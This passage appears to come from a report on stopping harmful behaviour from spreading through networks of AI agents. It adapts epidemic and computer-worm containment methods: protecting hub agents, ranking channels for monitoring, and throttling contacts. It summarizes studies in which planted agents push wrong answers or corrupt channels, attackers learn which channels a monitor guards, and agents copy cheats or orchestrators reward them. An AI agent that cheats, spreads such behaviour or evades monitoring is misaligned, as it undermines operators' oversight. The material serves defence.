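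That result applies only to infinitely large networks. In a finite network, the required fraction is below 100% but can still be impractical. With Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's settings, their approximate formula gives 61% for a network of 1,000 members and 81% for a million. Targeted immunization needed only about 16% in their simulations. Their formula for the targeted threshold, exp(−2/mλ), where *m* is the smallest degree and λ the spreading rate, gives only 7% for the same settings. The formula is useful for predicting the direction of the effect, but too inaccurate for deciding how many members to immunize.

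The researchers repeated the comparison on a map of the internet with 6,313 nodes. Immunizing a random quarter of the nodes cut the number infected by less than half, while a very small amount of targeted immunization was enough to end the infection. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, the same two physicists argue that differences in how many links computers have explain why computer viruses of the late 1990s could be both rare and persistent. Viruses that became established typically infected no more than about one computer in a thousand, yet types of virus persisted for 6 to 14 months on average, even though antivirus software was available within weeks. If computers all had similar numbers of links, this pattern would occur only when a virus's spreading rate was almost exactly at the threshold, whereas in a scale-free network it occurs across a wide range of low spreading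 rates.

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe simulated outbreaks that reached the hubs first and then spread to members with fewer and fewer links. An operator who waits for an outbreak before protecting the hubs will often find them already affected.

### Finding hubs without a map

Targeted immunization requires the degree of every agent. An operator with complete read logs has that information, but nobody may have it for a network in which agents belong to different owners. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed a way around this called acquaintance immunization:

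1. Pick an agent at random.
2. Pick one of its neighbors at random.
3. Immunize the neighbor, not the agent picked first.
4. Repeat until enough agents are immune.

It works because links tend to lead to hubs, which is also why hubs raise R. In the example, a random agent has a 10% chance of being a hub, while a random neighbor of a random agent has a 53% chance.

To find how many picks are needed, let *p* be the number of picks per agent in the network (170 picks among 1,000 agents give p = 0.17). A neighbor with *k* links fails to name a particular agent with probability e^(−p/k). Let ν be the average of this probability over the agents that links lead to. An agent with *k* links then escapes immunization with probability ν^k, which falls quickly as *k* rises. Cohen and colleagues show that growth stops when

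Σ P(k) · k(k − 1)/⟨k⟩ · ν^(k−2) · e^(−2p/k) = 1/T

Without the two factors containing *p*, this is the condition that R equals 1. The factors give the chance that an agent reached along a link has not been immunized, given that the agent at the other end has not been immunized either.

For the example, the solution is p ≈ 0.17 and ν ≈ 0.978. An ordinary agent escapes immunization with probability 0.978⁴, or about 91%, and a hub with probability 0.978⁴⁰, or about 41%, which is very close to the 42% of hubs that can safely remain unimmunized. Some agents are picked more than once, so the 170 picks immunize about 135 different agents (13.5% of the network), 59 of them hubs. The other 76 or so immunizations are wasted on ordinary agents because the method doesn't know where the hubs are.

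All three percentages depend on T:

| T | R | Chosen at random | Acquaintance method | Hubs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 54% | 13.5% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 77% | 23% | 8% |
| 1 | 22 | 95% | 42% | 37% |

If every link transmits, the ordinary agents can sustain the spread by themselves, so the operator has to immunize all 100 hubs and about 270 others. T can come close to 1, as it did for the accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments. Protecting hubs stops the spread with few immunizations only when transmission along a single link is fairly unlikely, which is a reason to combine it with measures that lower T everywhere.

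Cohen and colleagues calculated that, for scale-free networks in general, their method lowers the fraction of members that must be protected from nearly 100% to about 25%. It also helped in networks with only moderate differences in degree. They expected it to be hard to manipulate because members report on others, not themselves. An operator with partial logs can pick a random agent and a random item from its reading history, without asking the agents anything. The same procedure finds heavily read files and outside pages.

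Asking for a well-connected neighbor closes most of the remaining gap. In *Improving immunization strategies*, Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007) had each sampled member name a random neighbor with at least a certain number of links, or nobody if it had no such neighbor. With a cutoff of seven links, the fraction of members that had to be immunized fell from 26% to 6%, close to what full knowledge of the network achieves. Even a cutoff of four kept it below 10%. In the example, any cutoff between 5 and 40 links would limit the choice to hubs, and a little over 90 picks would find the 59 needed.

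Gallos and colleagues found that asking each member for its best-connected neighbor can fail, because nearly everyone names the same few hubs and the rest of the network stays connected. Holme, in *Efficient local strategies for vaccination and network attack*, avoids this by moving through the network. Each step immunizes whichever neighbor of the last immunized member has the most links leading out of that member's neighborhood. Holme found this to be the most efficient local strategy in many realistic situations.

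The gains are smaller in networks with less extreme hubs. *Efficient vaccination strategies for epidemic control using network information* (2018) simulated outbreaks on the contact networks of 75 villages, where the median person had six contacts. Random vaccination cut the number of cases by 32%, and vaccinating a named friend cut it by a further 11%. Vaccinating people with more contacts than the median cut cases by 48% in total. Choosing the people with the most contacts did markedly better, and recording only three contacts per person worked about as well as knowing the whole network.

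### Choosing by position in the network

Degree counts an agent's links but ignores where they lead. An agent with few links that is the only connection between two large teams may need protection more than one with many links inside a single team. Betweenness centrality accounts for this by measuring the share of shortest paths between other agents that pass through a given agent. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues list choosing agents by betweenness among the most effective strategies, particularly if the operator recalculates it after each removal. Calculating betweenness requires a map of the whole network.

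Collective influence also takes an agent's surroundings into account. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, score agent *i* as

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σ (kⱼ − 1)

where the sum runs over all agents *j* exactly ℓ steps away. The procedure is to remove the agent with the highest score, recalculate, and repeat until the network falls into small pieces. With ℓ = 1, an agent with five links to hubs of 40 links each scores 4 × 5 × 39 = 780. An agent with 20 links to agents that have two links each scores only 19 × 20 × 1 = 380, despite having four times as many links.

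Morone and Makse found that breaking up a network of Twitter users took about 50% more removals when users were ranked by degree or similar measures than when they were ranked by collective influence. One reason was that most hubs were linked to one another, so removing one more changed little. Breaking the network into pieces corresponds to T = 1. When T is low, R can fall below 1 while the network is still connected, and the simpler ranking by degree may be good enough.

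The agents that spread a behavior furthest are not always the best ones to immunize. An agent inside a densely linked core can start a large outbreak, but removing it does little to limit the spread, because the behavior can take many other paths through the core. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no single measure had emerged as the best for identifying superspreaders across different networks and diseases.

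A more recent simulation suggests that the choice of measure often matters less than the decision to target at all. In *Optimal Strategies to Contain and Prevent the Spread of Diseases in Group-structured Populations*, Rao, Patwardhan and Radicchi (2026) modeled people who belong to groups in two settings, which for agents might be a chat channel and a shared folder. The groups had the same members in both settings in the correlated version and were unrelated in the uncorrelated version. They immunized some members, started an SIR outbreak and averaged the results of 5,000 runs.

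In the correlated networks, immunizing the top 20% by degree made outbreaks more than ten times smaller than immunizing a random 20%. Choosing members by collective influence, or by a form of degree that adapts as members are removed, also made outbreaks more than ten times smaller. Targeting helped less in the uncorrelated networks. No member of either kind of network had more than ten links, so targeting can help even without enormous hubs. But 20% is a lot of agents to protect, and the tenfold ratio is specific to that coverage. Such ratios become very large wherever one strategy has crossed the threshold and the other has not. The simulations also didn't model AI agents or use measured contacts.

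The result gives operators a reason to set up a separate channel and folder for each team, with the same members in both. Mixing the memberships creates extra routes between teams and makes hub protection less effective.

### Unknown and changing links

All of these calculations assume that the operator knows the links or can sample them fairly. A hub that nobody has listed, such as an unapproved message board, stays unprotected however good the ranking is.

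When some agents have far more links than others, missing even a few hubs can undo the benefit of protecting the rest. Vidondo, Schwehm and colleagues (2012), in *Finding and removing highly connected individuals using suboptimal vaccines*, simulated smallpox in a population of 100,000 with a highly skewed contact network. Isolation and contact tracing alone left more than half the population infected. They then simulated asking a random 4% of people to list their contacts and vaccinating the 10% of the population named most often, which reduced the median outbreak to under 2,000 cases. But when vaccination failed in a random tenth of the selected people, the disease could still spread through the network almost as easily as before. Keeping those people under surveillance restored most of the benefit.

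Failed immunizations matter far less in the 1,000-agent example because all its hubs are the same size. If immunization fails 10% of the time, the operator only has to treat about 65 hubs instead of 59. In a skewed network, one missed hub may be much larger than all the others, so the largest hubs should have a second safeguard, and someone should check that the first one works.

Links also change over time. Vidondo and colleagues warn that people identified as highly connected before an outbreak may no longer be highly connected once it starts. Agents can change roles between tasks, so an operator may do better to protect the role, channel or file than the agent that was busiest last week.

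### Tight communities

Ranking by degree also works less well when a network consists of tight groups with few links between them. Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, built networks of this kind and found that degree and betweenness became less related as the groups grew more separate. When there was only enough vaccine for a small share of members, choosing those that bridged groups prevented more cases than choosing those with the most links. Random-walk centrality, which counts all the paths through a member but gives short ones more weight, produced the best results, both in these networks and in social networks from five American universities.

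Salathé and Jones also give a method for finding bridges without a map of the network. It starts from a random member and moves from neighbor to neighbor until it reaches one that links back to no more than one member already visited. That member probably belongs to a new group, so it is a candidate for immunization. The method usually matched or beat acquaintance immunization. It did worse when the groups were so separate that outbreaks rarely left them, because protecting bridges does not help the group where the outbreak starts. *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2013) refines the idea by searching for bridges with many links to other groups.

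### Complex contagion

The formulas treat each contact as an independent chance of transmission, but some behaviors don't spread that way. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Centola and Macy distinguish simple contagion, in which one contact can be enough, from complex contagion, in which people adopt something only after several sources affirm it. Their examples of complex contagion include risky social movements and unproven technologies.

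*The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) illustrates the difference with a network in which a member adopts a behavior only after two of its neighbors have. A single affected member can't start an outbreak in this network. An operator who tested it by planting one affected agent would never see the behavior spread, even if two affected agents planted side by side would have set off a cascade.

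Whether hubs are easy or hard to convert depends on how the threshold is defined. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) describes classic models as setting it at the same fraction of each member's links. Suppose that fraction is a quarter and 1% of the agents in the 1,000-agent network are affected, scattered at random. An ordinary agent needs one affected neighbor out of four and has about a 4% chance of having one. A hub needs ten out of 40, which practically never happens. Under this rule, hubs block the spread early on, and immunizing them is mostly wasted effort.

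The result reverses if every agent needs the same number of affected neighbors to convert it. If that number is two, a hub has a 6% chance of adopting the behavior, compared with 0.06% for an ordinary agent, so protecting hubs matters even more than in simple contagion.

Complex contagion also changes which links between groups are dangerous. A long tie, which links distant parts of a network, gives a simple contagion a shortcut. Centola and Macy found that it can slow a complex one, because one link exposes an agent to only one source. Complex contagions need wide bridges, in which several members of one group have links to members of another. *Complex contagions* (2022) adds that wide bridges can form between distant groups on social media. An operator facing this kind of spread should look for pairs of teams with many overlapping links, as well as for single agents that connect teams.

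The argument against long ties is weaker if members sometimes adopt a behavior before reaching their threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that long ties speed up the spread under this kind of noise. Language-model agents normally generate their output with some randomness, so the same agent may adopt a behavior in one run and not in the next. It would therefore be risky to leave single links between teams unprotected.

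The evidence on agents so far looks closer to simple contagion, at least for copied techniques. In Vaid's experiment, the first visible cheat accounted for most of the increase in cheating. If agents had needed to see two or three cheats before copying them, the first would have had little effect. Beliefs that spread by persuasion could behave differently. An operator can test this by exposing agents to one, two and three independent sources and checking whether adoption jumps after the first or only later.

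## Protecting the best-connected agents: what has been observed

Most experiments on hubs in agent networks put the harmful agent at the hub and measure the damage. They show how dangerous a compromised hub is, but give only indirect evidence of how much an operator gains by protecting a healthy one. Studies of social platforms come closer to testing protection, because platforms have removed some of their most active spreaders and researchers have measured what happened afterward.

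### Small teams of agents

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) linked six GPT-4o-mini agents in five ways. They instructed one agent to argue for wrong answers. The other five answered questions, read their neighbors' answers and revised their own over ten rounds. The table shows their accuracy on 153 true-or-false statements.

| Network | Links of the harmful agent | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 10 |
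|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Complete (all linked) | 5 | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Ring | 2 | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Tree | 2 | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Star | 5 | 95.0% | 66.8% |

Accuracy on the star network fell by 28 points, or 29.7% of its starting value. Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected networks are less safe, but the harmful agent's position also differed between networks. Their centrality values match a harmful agent at the hub of the star and at one end of the chain. The values for the star also fit a network with five outer agents linked in a ring around the hub, rather than a pure star.

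That would explain why the complete network, the most connected, did better than three of the others. Each honest agent in it read one wrong answer alongside four from honest agents, compared with one alongside only two in the star.

The content mattered as much as the network. In the star network, accuracy fell by 16% on commonsense questions but by only 2% on math problems. When the harmful agent promoted stereotypes instead, the other agents still identified them correctly at least 99.6% of the time in every network. Protecting a hub therefore gains little against content like this, which agents hardly ever adopt.

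In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) placed the harmful agent at different positions in the same star network to separate the effect of its position from that of the network's shape. Six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one of them insisted on a wrong answer. The researchers used only questions that all the honest agents got right without interference, and counted how many honest agents switched to a wrong answer. Averaged over six models, 65% switched when the harmful agent was the hub and 24% when it was on the edge, compared with 33% in a complete network. Whether a star is more or less dangerous than a complete network therefore depends on which agent turns harmful.

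Abedini and colleagues explain this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in groups. Let ψ be the weight an agent ends up giving to its peers, with 1 − ψ left for its own initial opinion, and let *w* be the share of its attention that goes to the harmful agent. The harmful agent's weight in the others' final opinions is then

- ψ if it is the hub of a star
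- ψw/(1 − ψ(1 − w)) in a complete network

With ψ = 0.7 and equal attention to five peers (w = 0.2), these come to 70% and 32%. For a harmful agent on the edge of a star, the figure is 18%. The pattern is close to the measured one, although these figures are weights in an opinion and the measured ones are for switched answers.

The formula for the hub does not contain *w*, because the outer agents receive messages only from the hub. Adding honest agents therefore dilutes a harmful agent's influence when it is on the edge, but not when it is at the hub. In the experiments, growing the team from four to eight agents helped least when the harmful agent was at the hub.

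The experiments did not separately test the effect of hardening an honest hub, but the same model gives a rough estimate. If the harmful agent is one of the outer agents, halving ψ at the hub alone cuts the harmful agent's weight in the others' opinions from 18% to 7%, while halving ψ at a single outer agent cuts that weight only to 15%.

### Large simulated populations

A team of six has room for only one real hub, but Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. The agents played a naming game in which two linked agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Querying live models at every meeting would have cost too much, so the researchers used tables of how four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) choose given the results of their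 last five meetings.

To test how easily a few agents could overturn a convention, researchers started with 10,000 agents that all agreed on one word. They then made some agents always use a second word, and searched for the smallest share of these committed agents that flipped the population in at least half of 200 runs. They did this for 11 pairs of words, with each word in turn as the starting convention, on two kinds of network, an unequal one where agents had between 4 and 100 links and a nearly equal one where most had 4 or 5.

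| Position of committed agents | Unequal network: share of agents | Unequal network: share of link ends | Nearly equal network: share of agents | Nearly equal network: share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 12% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

The shares of agents are medians from the simulations. The shares of link ends come from applying each network's degree distribution to those medians, and these shares are almost the same wherever the committed agents are in the network. Hubs seem to matter here simply because they take part in more meetings. The simulation picks a random link each time, so a typical hub, with about 55 links, meets others more than 12 times as often as an agent with four or five. This is another reason for operators to rank agents by how often others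 read them instead of by their number of links.

In every condition, placing the committed minority in the best-connected positions worked at least as well as placing it at random. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely, however. At the hubs, the mean share was 9%, more than three times the median. Some conventions that Llama agents started with collapsed without any committed agents, while in 27 conditions at least 95% of the population had to be committed.

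The game is also much simpler than real work, and the models are old. But its agents respond to several recent meetings rather than a single contact, so hubs can also matter for behaviors that need repeated exposure to spread. Each message from the committed agents was an ordinary word, so a filter for malicious content would not have caught it.

### Ranking channels for monitoring

Checking every message is slow and blocks some harmless ones. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks the channels between agents so that an operator can check the most important ones first. The ranking doesn't require a record of past attacks.

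The score for each channel is the unweighted average of its rank on eight measures. Six come from the network diagram. A channel scores higher if many shortest paths run through it or if no short detour exists. It scores lower if the agents at either end have many other links, because a well-connected agent can check one source against another. For the other two measures, the operator runs ordinary tasks with the channel removed or its messages replaced with filler, and records how far accuracy drops.

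To test MESA's ranking of channels, Li and colleagues corrupted one channel at a time and recorded when a correct decision became wrong. In a simulated customer-service team, the most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. Watching the top 10% of channels in MESA's ranking covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random. The best possible 10%, chosen with knowledge of the attack results, covered 39.6%.

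Ranking by the network diagram alone covered only 16.9%, hardly better than chance. Most of the gain came from the two test-run measures, which suggests that an operator of a small team should find out which messages the work depends on before relying on a centrality score. These networks had only five or six agents and at most 14 channels, so "10%" meant one or two channels.

Coverage assumes that a watched channel is a safe one. When Li and colleagues added a real detector, which checks whether a message agrees with the receiver's other evidence, the results were more modest:

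| Channels checked | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

By checking only a fifth of the channels, MESA achieved nearly all the protection this detector could give. But about two-thirds of attacks succeeded even when the detector checked every channel, so a better detector would help more than a better ranking.

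Guarding channels by a fixed ranking also lets an attacker work out which ones to avoid. In three of the sparser networks, the defender guarded two channels and the attacker corrupted three. An attacker who knew the ranking but not which channels were guarded succeeded 9.2% of the time, compared with 58.3% for one who knew the guarded channels. Drawing the two guarded channels at random from the top four before each run raised the first rate to 12.8% and lowered the second to 47.8%. The draw takes little effort and makes sense wherever an attacker might learn the ranking.

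In *MESA*, Li and colleagues found that chains were the most vulnerable networks and complete networks, where every agent is linked to every other, were the least. In customer service, attacks succeeded on average about 35% of the time in chains and 10% in complete networks. In *NetSafe*, Yu and colleagues found the chain safest in two of their three tests. The two studies tested different threats. In *NetSafe*, a persistent harmful agent argued with all its neighbors, so more links meant more victims. In *MESA*, a single channel carried false information, and more links gave the receiver more chances to notice it. Operators worried about a compromised agent should therefore limit its links, while those worried about a corrupted message should give important decisions a second source.

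*MESA* measures damage to the final decision rather than the number of agents affected, so the channel that matters most for a refund decision may not be the one that spreads a behavior furthest. The ranking of channels also matters less when agents hold the same information. In a debate task where every agent saw the question, attacks that corrupted a channel succeeded only about 7% of the time.

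### Accounts that shared most false news

Social platforms offer much larger networks, with years of records. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, matched 664,391 Twitter accounts to registered US voters and followed them from August to November 2020. Of these accounts, 2,107 (0.3%) posted 80% of the links to fake-news sites. The researchers classified whole sites as fake news rather than checking each story.

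About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one of these supersharers, who supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. They were the only source of fake news for 11.3% of their followers. At most about 7% of the supersharers appeared to be bots. Three-quarters of the average supersharer's posts were retweets.

Supersharers of fake news on Twitter stood out more for their activity than for their connections. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024) that the median supersharer had 1,148 followers, compared with 163 for the panel. The average supersharer posted 2.8 links a day to fake-news sites, compared with 0.01 for the average panelist. An operator who looked only for accounts with the most followers would have missed many supersharers. The equivalent in an agent network is an agent with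 a moderate number of readers that puts harmful content in nearly everything it writes.

In the supplement, the researchers also tested whether a platform could have found these accounts in time. Using August data alone, they identified 1,639 accounts as the heaviest sharers. Those accounts then posted 66.8% of the panel's fake-news links from September to November. An operator can run the same test on read logs.

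The 66.8% figure estimates what suspension would have removed if nothing else had changed. It assumes that the suspended users would not have opened new accounts and that nobody else would have posted the same links. It also leaves out any further reduction from followers having less to pass on.

Twitter had suspended 23% of the supersharers by December 2021, but 85% of those suspensions came in January 2021, after the election.

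### What happened when platforms removed accounts

After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a *Nature* paper by McCabe and colleagues that studied the effects of the removals by following more than 500,000 Twitter users between June 2020 and February 2021.

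The share of posts linking to misinformation dropped sharply after the removals. Part of the drop was automatic, because removed accounts couldn't post. But users who had followed the removed accounts and stayed on Twitter also shared less misinformation, and many others who had spread it left voluntarily. The number of users in the sample who shared QAnon conspiracy content fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

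McCabe and colleagues could not determine how much of the drop the removals caused. The attack, the news coverage and the end of the election dispute all happened within days of the removals, and any of them could have made people post less about election fraud. Misinformation fell soon after the 2016 vote, but after the 2020 vote it stayed high until January 6, which makes a gradual loss of interest a less likely explanation. This comparison still can't separate the effect of the removals from the shock of the attack.

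Facebook's removals allow a cleaner comparison because they did not all follow one event. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six operations in which Facebook removed known members of banned hate organizations. They compared the change in the affected audience with the change in a comparison group over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). On average, the audience viewed and produced less hateful content afterwards, and people at the edges of the network engaged with one another less. Those closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash in the short term.

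These results concern the audience, so they don't simply reflect the absence of the removed members' own posts. But removal took away both the leaders and the content they had posted, and it is unclear from the study which mattered more. Some of the activity may also have moved to other sites.

When activity moves elsewhere, it can cancel the gain from disrupting a network. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* used browsing records to show that when the social network Parler went offline after January 6, 2021, activity on similar sites such as Rumble and Gab rose by almost exactly as much as activity on Parler fell. Closing a whole site is different from removing its hubs, though. Parler's users still wanted to meet and could easily switch to another site.

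Removed users can also become more active on the site they join next. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 15 million posts on Gettr, another alternative site, with 12 million tweets. Users whom Twitter had banned were more likely to stay active on Gettr than users who had accounts on both sites, although the two groups posted similar content.

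The two findings are compatible, because removal can reduce harm on one platform while total harm stays the same. The studies of Twitter and Facebook measured only harm on the platform itself. Agent operators are in a better position than platforms if they control every channel, because a removed agent then can't move to another one. That condition was not met in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

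### Hardening, monitoring, limiting or removing a hub

Removing a hub stops all transmission from it, but the system may be unable to work without that agent. In a star, the outer agents communicate only through the coordinator, so removing it ends their collaboration as well as the spread. Hardening is usually the better first choice for coordinators because it keeps their links in place. Abedini and colleagues tried prompts that made honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive. The prompts reduced the number of switched answers in most models but had little effect on Ministral-3-14B, the smallest. However, stubborn agents also ignore good arguments. This could be a serious problem in a coordinator, whose job is to combine other agents' findings, so the operator should measure how often it wrongly rejects honest reports.

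Monitoring preserves more function, but its effectiveness depends on the detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, 100 of which are hubs, R is about 2.2. Blocking a third of transmission at the hubs, roughly the rate at which Li and colleagues' detector prevented attacks, would lower R only to about 1.5, so the behavior would keep spreading. Monitoring at that level is useful for noticing an outbreak, but it needs to trigger a stronger response.

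One way to limit a hub is to give its messages less weight. Abedini and colleagues scored agents on ten questions with known answers and told the other agents how far to trust each one. For GPT-5 mini, this cut the share of switched answers from 19% to 2%. But when a harmful agent answered the test questions correctly and then started lying, the share rose to 83%. Continuing to check a random fifth of the questions lowered it to 35%. Such scores are especially dangerous for hubs, because a trusted coordinator has both reach and credibility.

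Limiting how much an account can share is simpler, but it blocks harmless content along with harmful content. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues calculated that a cap of 50 retweets a day would have removed 42% of the supersharers' fake-news posts and 46% of their other posts. Fewer than 1% of ordinary users would have hit the cap.

Splitting a hub limits its reach without losing any links. In the 1,000-agent example, dividing each hub's 40 links between two agents lowers R from 2.2 to about 1.1, and dividing them among three lowers it to about 0.8. Similarly, one coordinator for 30 workers could become three coordinators with ten workers each. This works only if the new agents are separate, because a memory file they all share would act as a new hub.

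Removing a hub makes most sense once it is affected, or when the system can do without it. If the operator replaces the hub with a clean copy, R returns to its old value unless the operator also hardens the copy or removes the carriers it will read.

Another agent may also replace the removed one as a hub. If the system assigns work based on test results, it may favor the next agent that cheats, as several orchestrators did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The operator should rank the hubs again after every removal and change whatever rule made the removed agent a hub.

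## Limiting how often and how fast agents reach one another

To protect hubs, the operator has to know which agents are hubs. Giving every agent the same limit doesn't require this, because only the busiest agents reach the limit. In the earlier network of 1,000 agents, R is about 2.2 because 100 hubs have 40 links each. If no affected agent could reach more than 16 others, R would fall to about 1. The limit would not restrict the 900 ordinary agents, which have only four links each.

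Throttling takes several forms. A contact cap limits how many agents one agent can reach in a given time, and some caps count only new contacts. A forwarding cap limits how many recipients a message can go to at once. A delay holds each message for a while before delivery. In a shared feed or searchable memory, the operator can rank some entries lower so that fewer agents read them. The operator can also remove standing links between agents that rarely need each other, though this can make the team's work less reliable.

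### Slowing spread or stopping it

Suppose that early in an outbreak each affected agent spreads the behavior to 0.4 others per hour and recovers at a rate of 0.1 per hour, so it stays affected for ten hours on average. R is then 0.4/0.1 = 4. The number of affected agents grows at a rate of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per hour, so it doubles every ln 2/0.3 ≈ 2.3 hours. The table shows what happens if a throttle halves transmission, with and without recovery.

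| Transmissions per affected agent per hour | Recoveries per affected agent per hour | R | Doubling time | Affected after 24 hours, starting from one | Eventually affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.3 hours | about 1,300 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 6.9 hours | 11 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0 | no limit | 1.7 hours | about 15,000 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0 | no limit | 3.5 hours | about 120 | 100% |

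The 24-hour figures are averages for a network much larger than the outbreak. The last column assumes that recovered agents are immune. If they can be affected again, the outbreak settles with 75% of agents affected at any moment in the first row and 50% in the second.

Halving transmission triples the doubling time when agents recover, but only doubles it when they don't. The throttle doesn't stop the outbreak in either case, but it gives operators more time to detect and clean affected agents. An operator who needs a day to respond has 11 affected agents to clean instead of about 1,300. Cleaning is also more effective with a throttle. Doubling the recovery rate to 0.2 would reduce R to 1 at the throttled transmission rate, but only to 2 at the original rate.

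*Efficient quarantining of scanning worms* (Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2006) turns this into a design rule for defenses against computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Spread above the threshold can be tolerable if the number of infected machines takes about as long to double as defenders need to develop and distribute a fix. A throttle that is adequate for a team that can reset its agents within minutes may therefore be too weak for a team that needs a week.

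Delay alone leaves R unchanged because every message still arrives. Holding each message for two hours in the example would raise the doubling time from 2.3 to 3.9 hours, but R would still be 4. The delay lowers R only if the operator deletes the waiting messages of any agent found to be affected. If affected agents recover only when the operator finds them, a hold of *D* hours multiplies R by e^(−0.1D). A two-hour hold then lowers R to 3.3, and a hold of about 14 hours lowers it to 1.

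### Capping total contacts

An agent limited to a set number of contacts per hour can still reach every other agent if it stays affected long enough. Capping the total number of different agents it can reach before someone checks it can stop the spread altogether. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, calculated how high this cap can be and still contain worms that find victims by trying random internet addresses.

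One of these worms, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001. About one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. If an infected machine can try at most *M* addresses and a share *p* of addresses are vulnerable, then

R = Mp

and the outbreak is certain to die out if M is no more than 1/p, which is 11,930 for Code Red. The worm's speed doesn't matter, because a fast worm simply uses up its allowance sooner.

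Sellke and colleagues proposed capping the number of different addresses each machine can contact over a long period, such as a month. A machine that reaches the cap goes offline until someone has checked it thoroughly. Every other machine gets the same check at the end of the period, before its counter returns to zero. These checks are essential because an infected machine whose counter is reset without one gets a new allowance of contacts.

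If ten machines are infected at the start and each machine can contact at most 10,000 different addresses, the model gives a 95% chance that the outbreak stays at or below 150 machines. The results of 1,000 simulated outbreaks closely matched this prediction. With a cap of 5,000 addresses, the model gives the same chance that the outbreak stays at or below 27 machines. In 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a cap of 5,000 would not have interrupted anyone's work.

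Agent networks have much less room between normal use and the threshold. A worm that guesses addresses nearly always misses, while an agent's messages go to other agents that will probably read them. The equivalent limit is

M ≤ 1/(carrying share × adoption probability)

With the earlier figures of a quarter and 30%, this allows 13 different readers between checks, but only one for the accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments. A coordinator may have dozens of legitimate readers, so a total cap can stop only behaviors that agents pass on fairly rarely. A filter that halves the adoption probability doubles the number of readers the operator can safely allow.

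### The virus throttle

Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), proposed limiting new contacts automatically. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy one connects less often, and frequently to machines it has contacted recently. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a working version:

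1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines and lets connections to them through immediately.
2. Once the list is full, connections to any other machine wait in a queue, which releases one destination per second.
3. If 100 connection attempts are waiting, the throttle blocks all further connections.

In tests, the throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, after a quarter of a second and one connection. A test worm that made 20 connection attempts per second ran for 5.4 seconds and made five connections before the throttle stopped it.

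Slower worms get more connections through before the queue fills. If a worm makes *v* attempts per second, one connection gets through each second and the queue grows by v − 1 per second, so it fills in 100/(v − 1) seconds. At 20 attempts per second, about five connections get through, which is the number Twycross and Williamson measured. At two attempts per second, 100 get through, and at one or fewer the queue never fills. If a quarter of all addresses are vulnerable and the machine has no other traffic, Ganesh and colleagues' formula gives R = 1.3 for the worm making 20 attempts per second and R = 25 for the one making two.

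Throttles also protected much less when only some machines had them. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 vulnerable machines and repeated each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines barely changed that time. With throttles on three-quarters, the worm reached about half of the machines in the same time and still had not reached all 16 after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, the worm could not spread at all.

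The throttle controls only what leaves a machine, so unprotected machines can still infect protected ones. Worm traffic fell by about a quarter when a quarter of machines had throttles, and by more than half when half of them did. Judging the defense by traffic alone would greatly overstate how well it worked.

A limit on a shared channel covers every agent that uses the channel. Limits on individual machines slow a worm roughly in proportion to how many machines have them, while a limit at a backbone router works about as well as a limit on every machine whose traffic passes through it. In an agent network, the equivalent of the router is the message delivery service or the shared file store.

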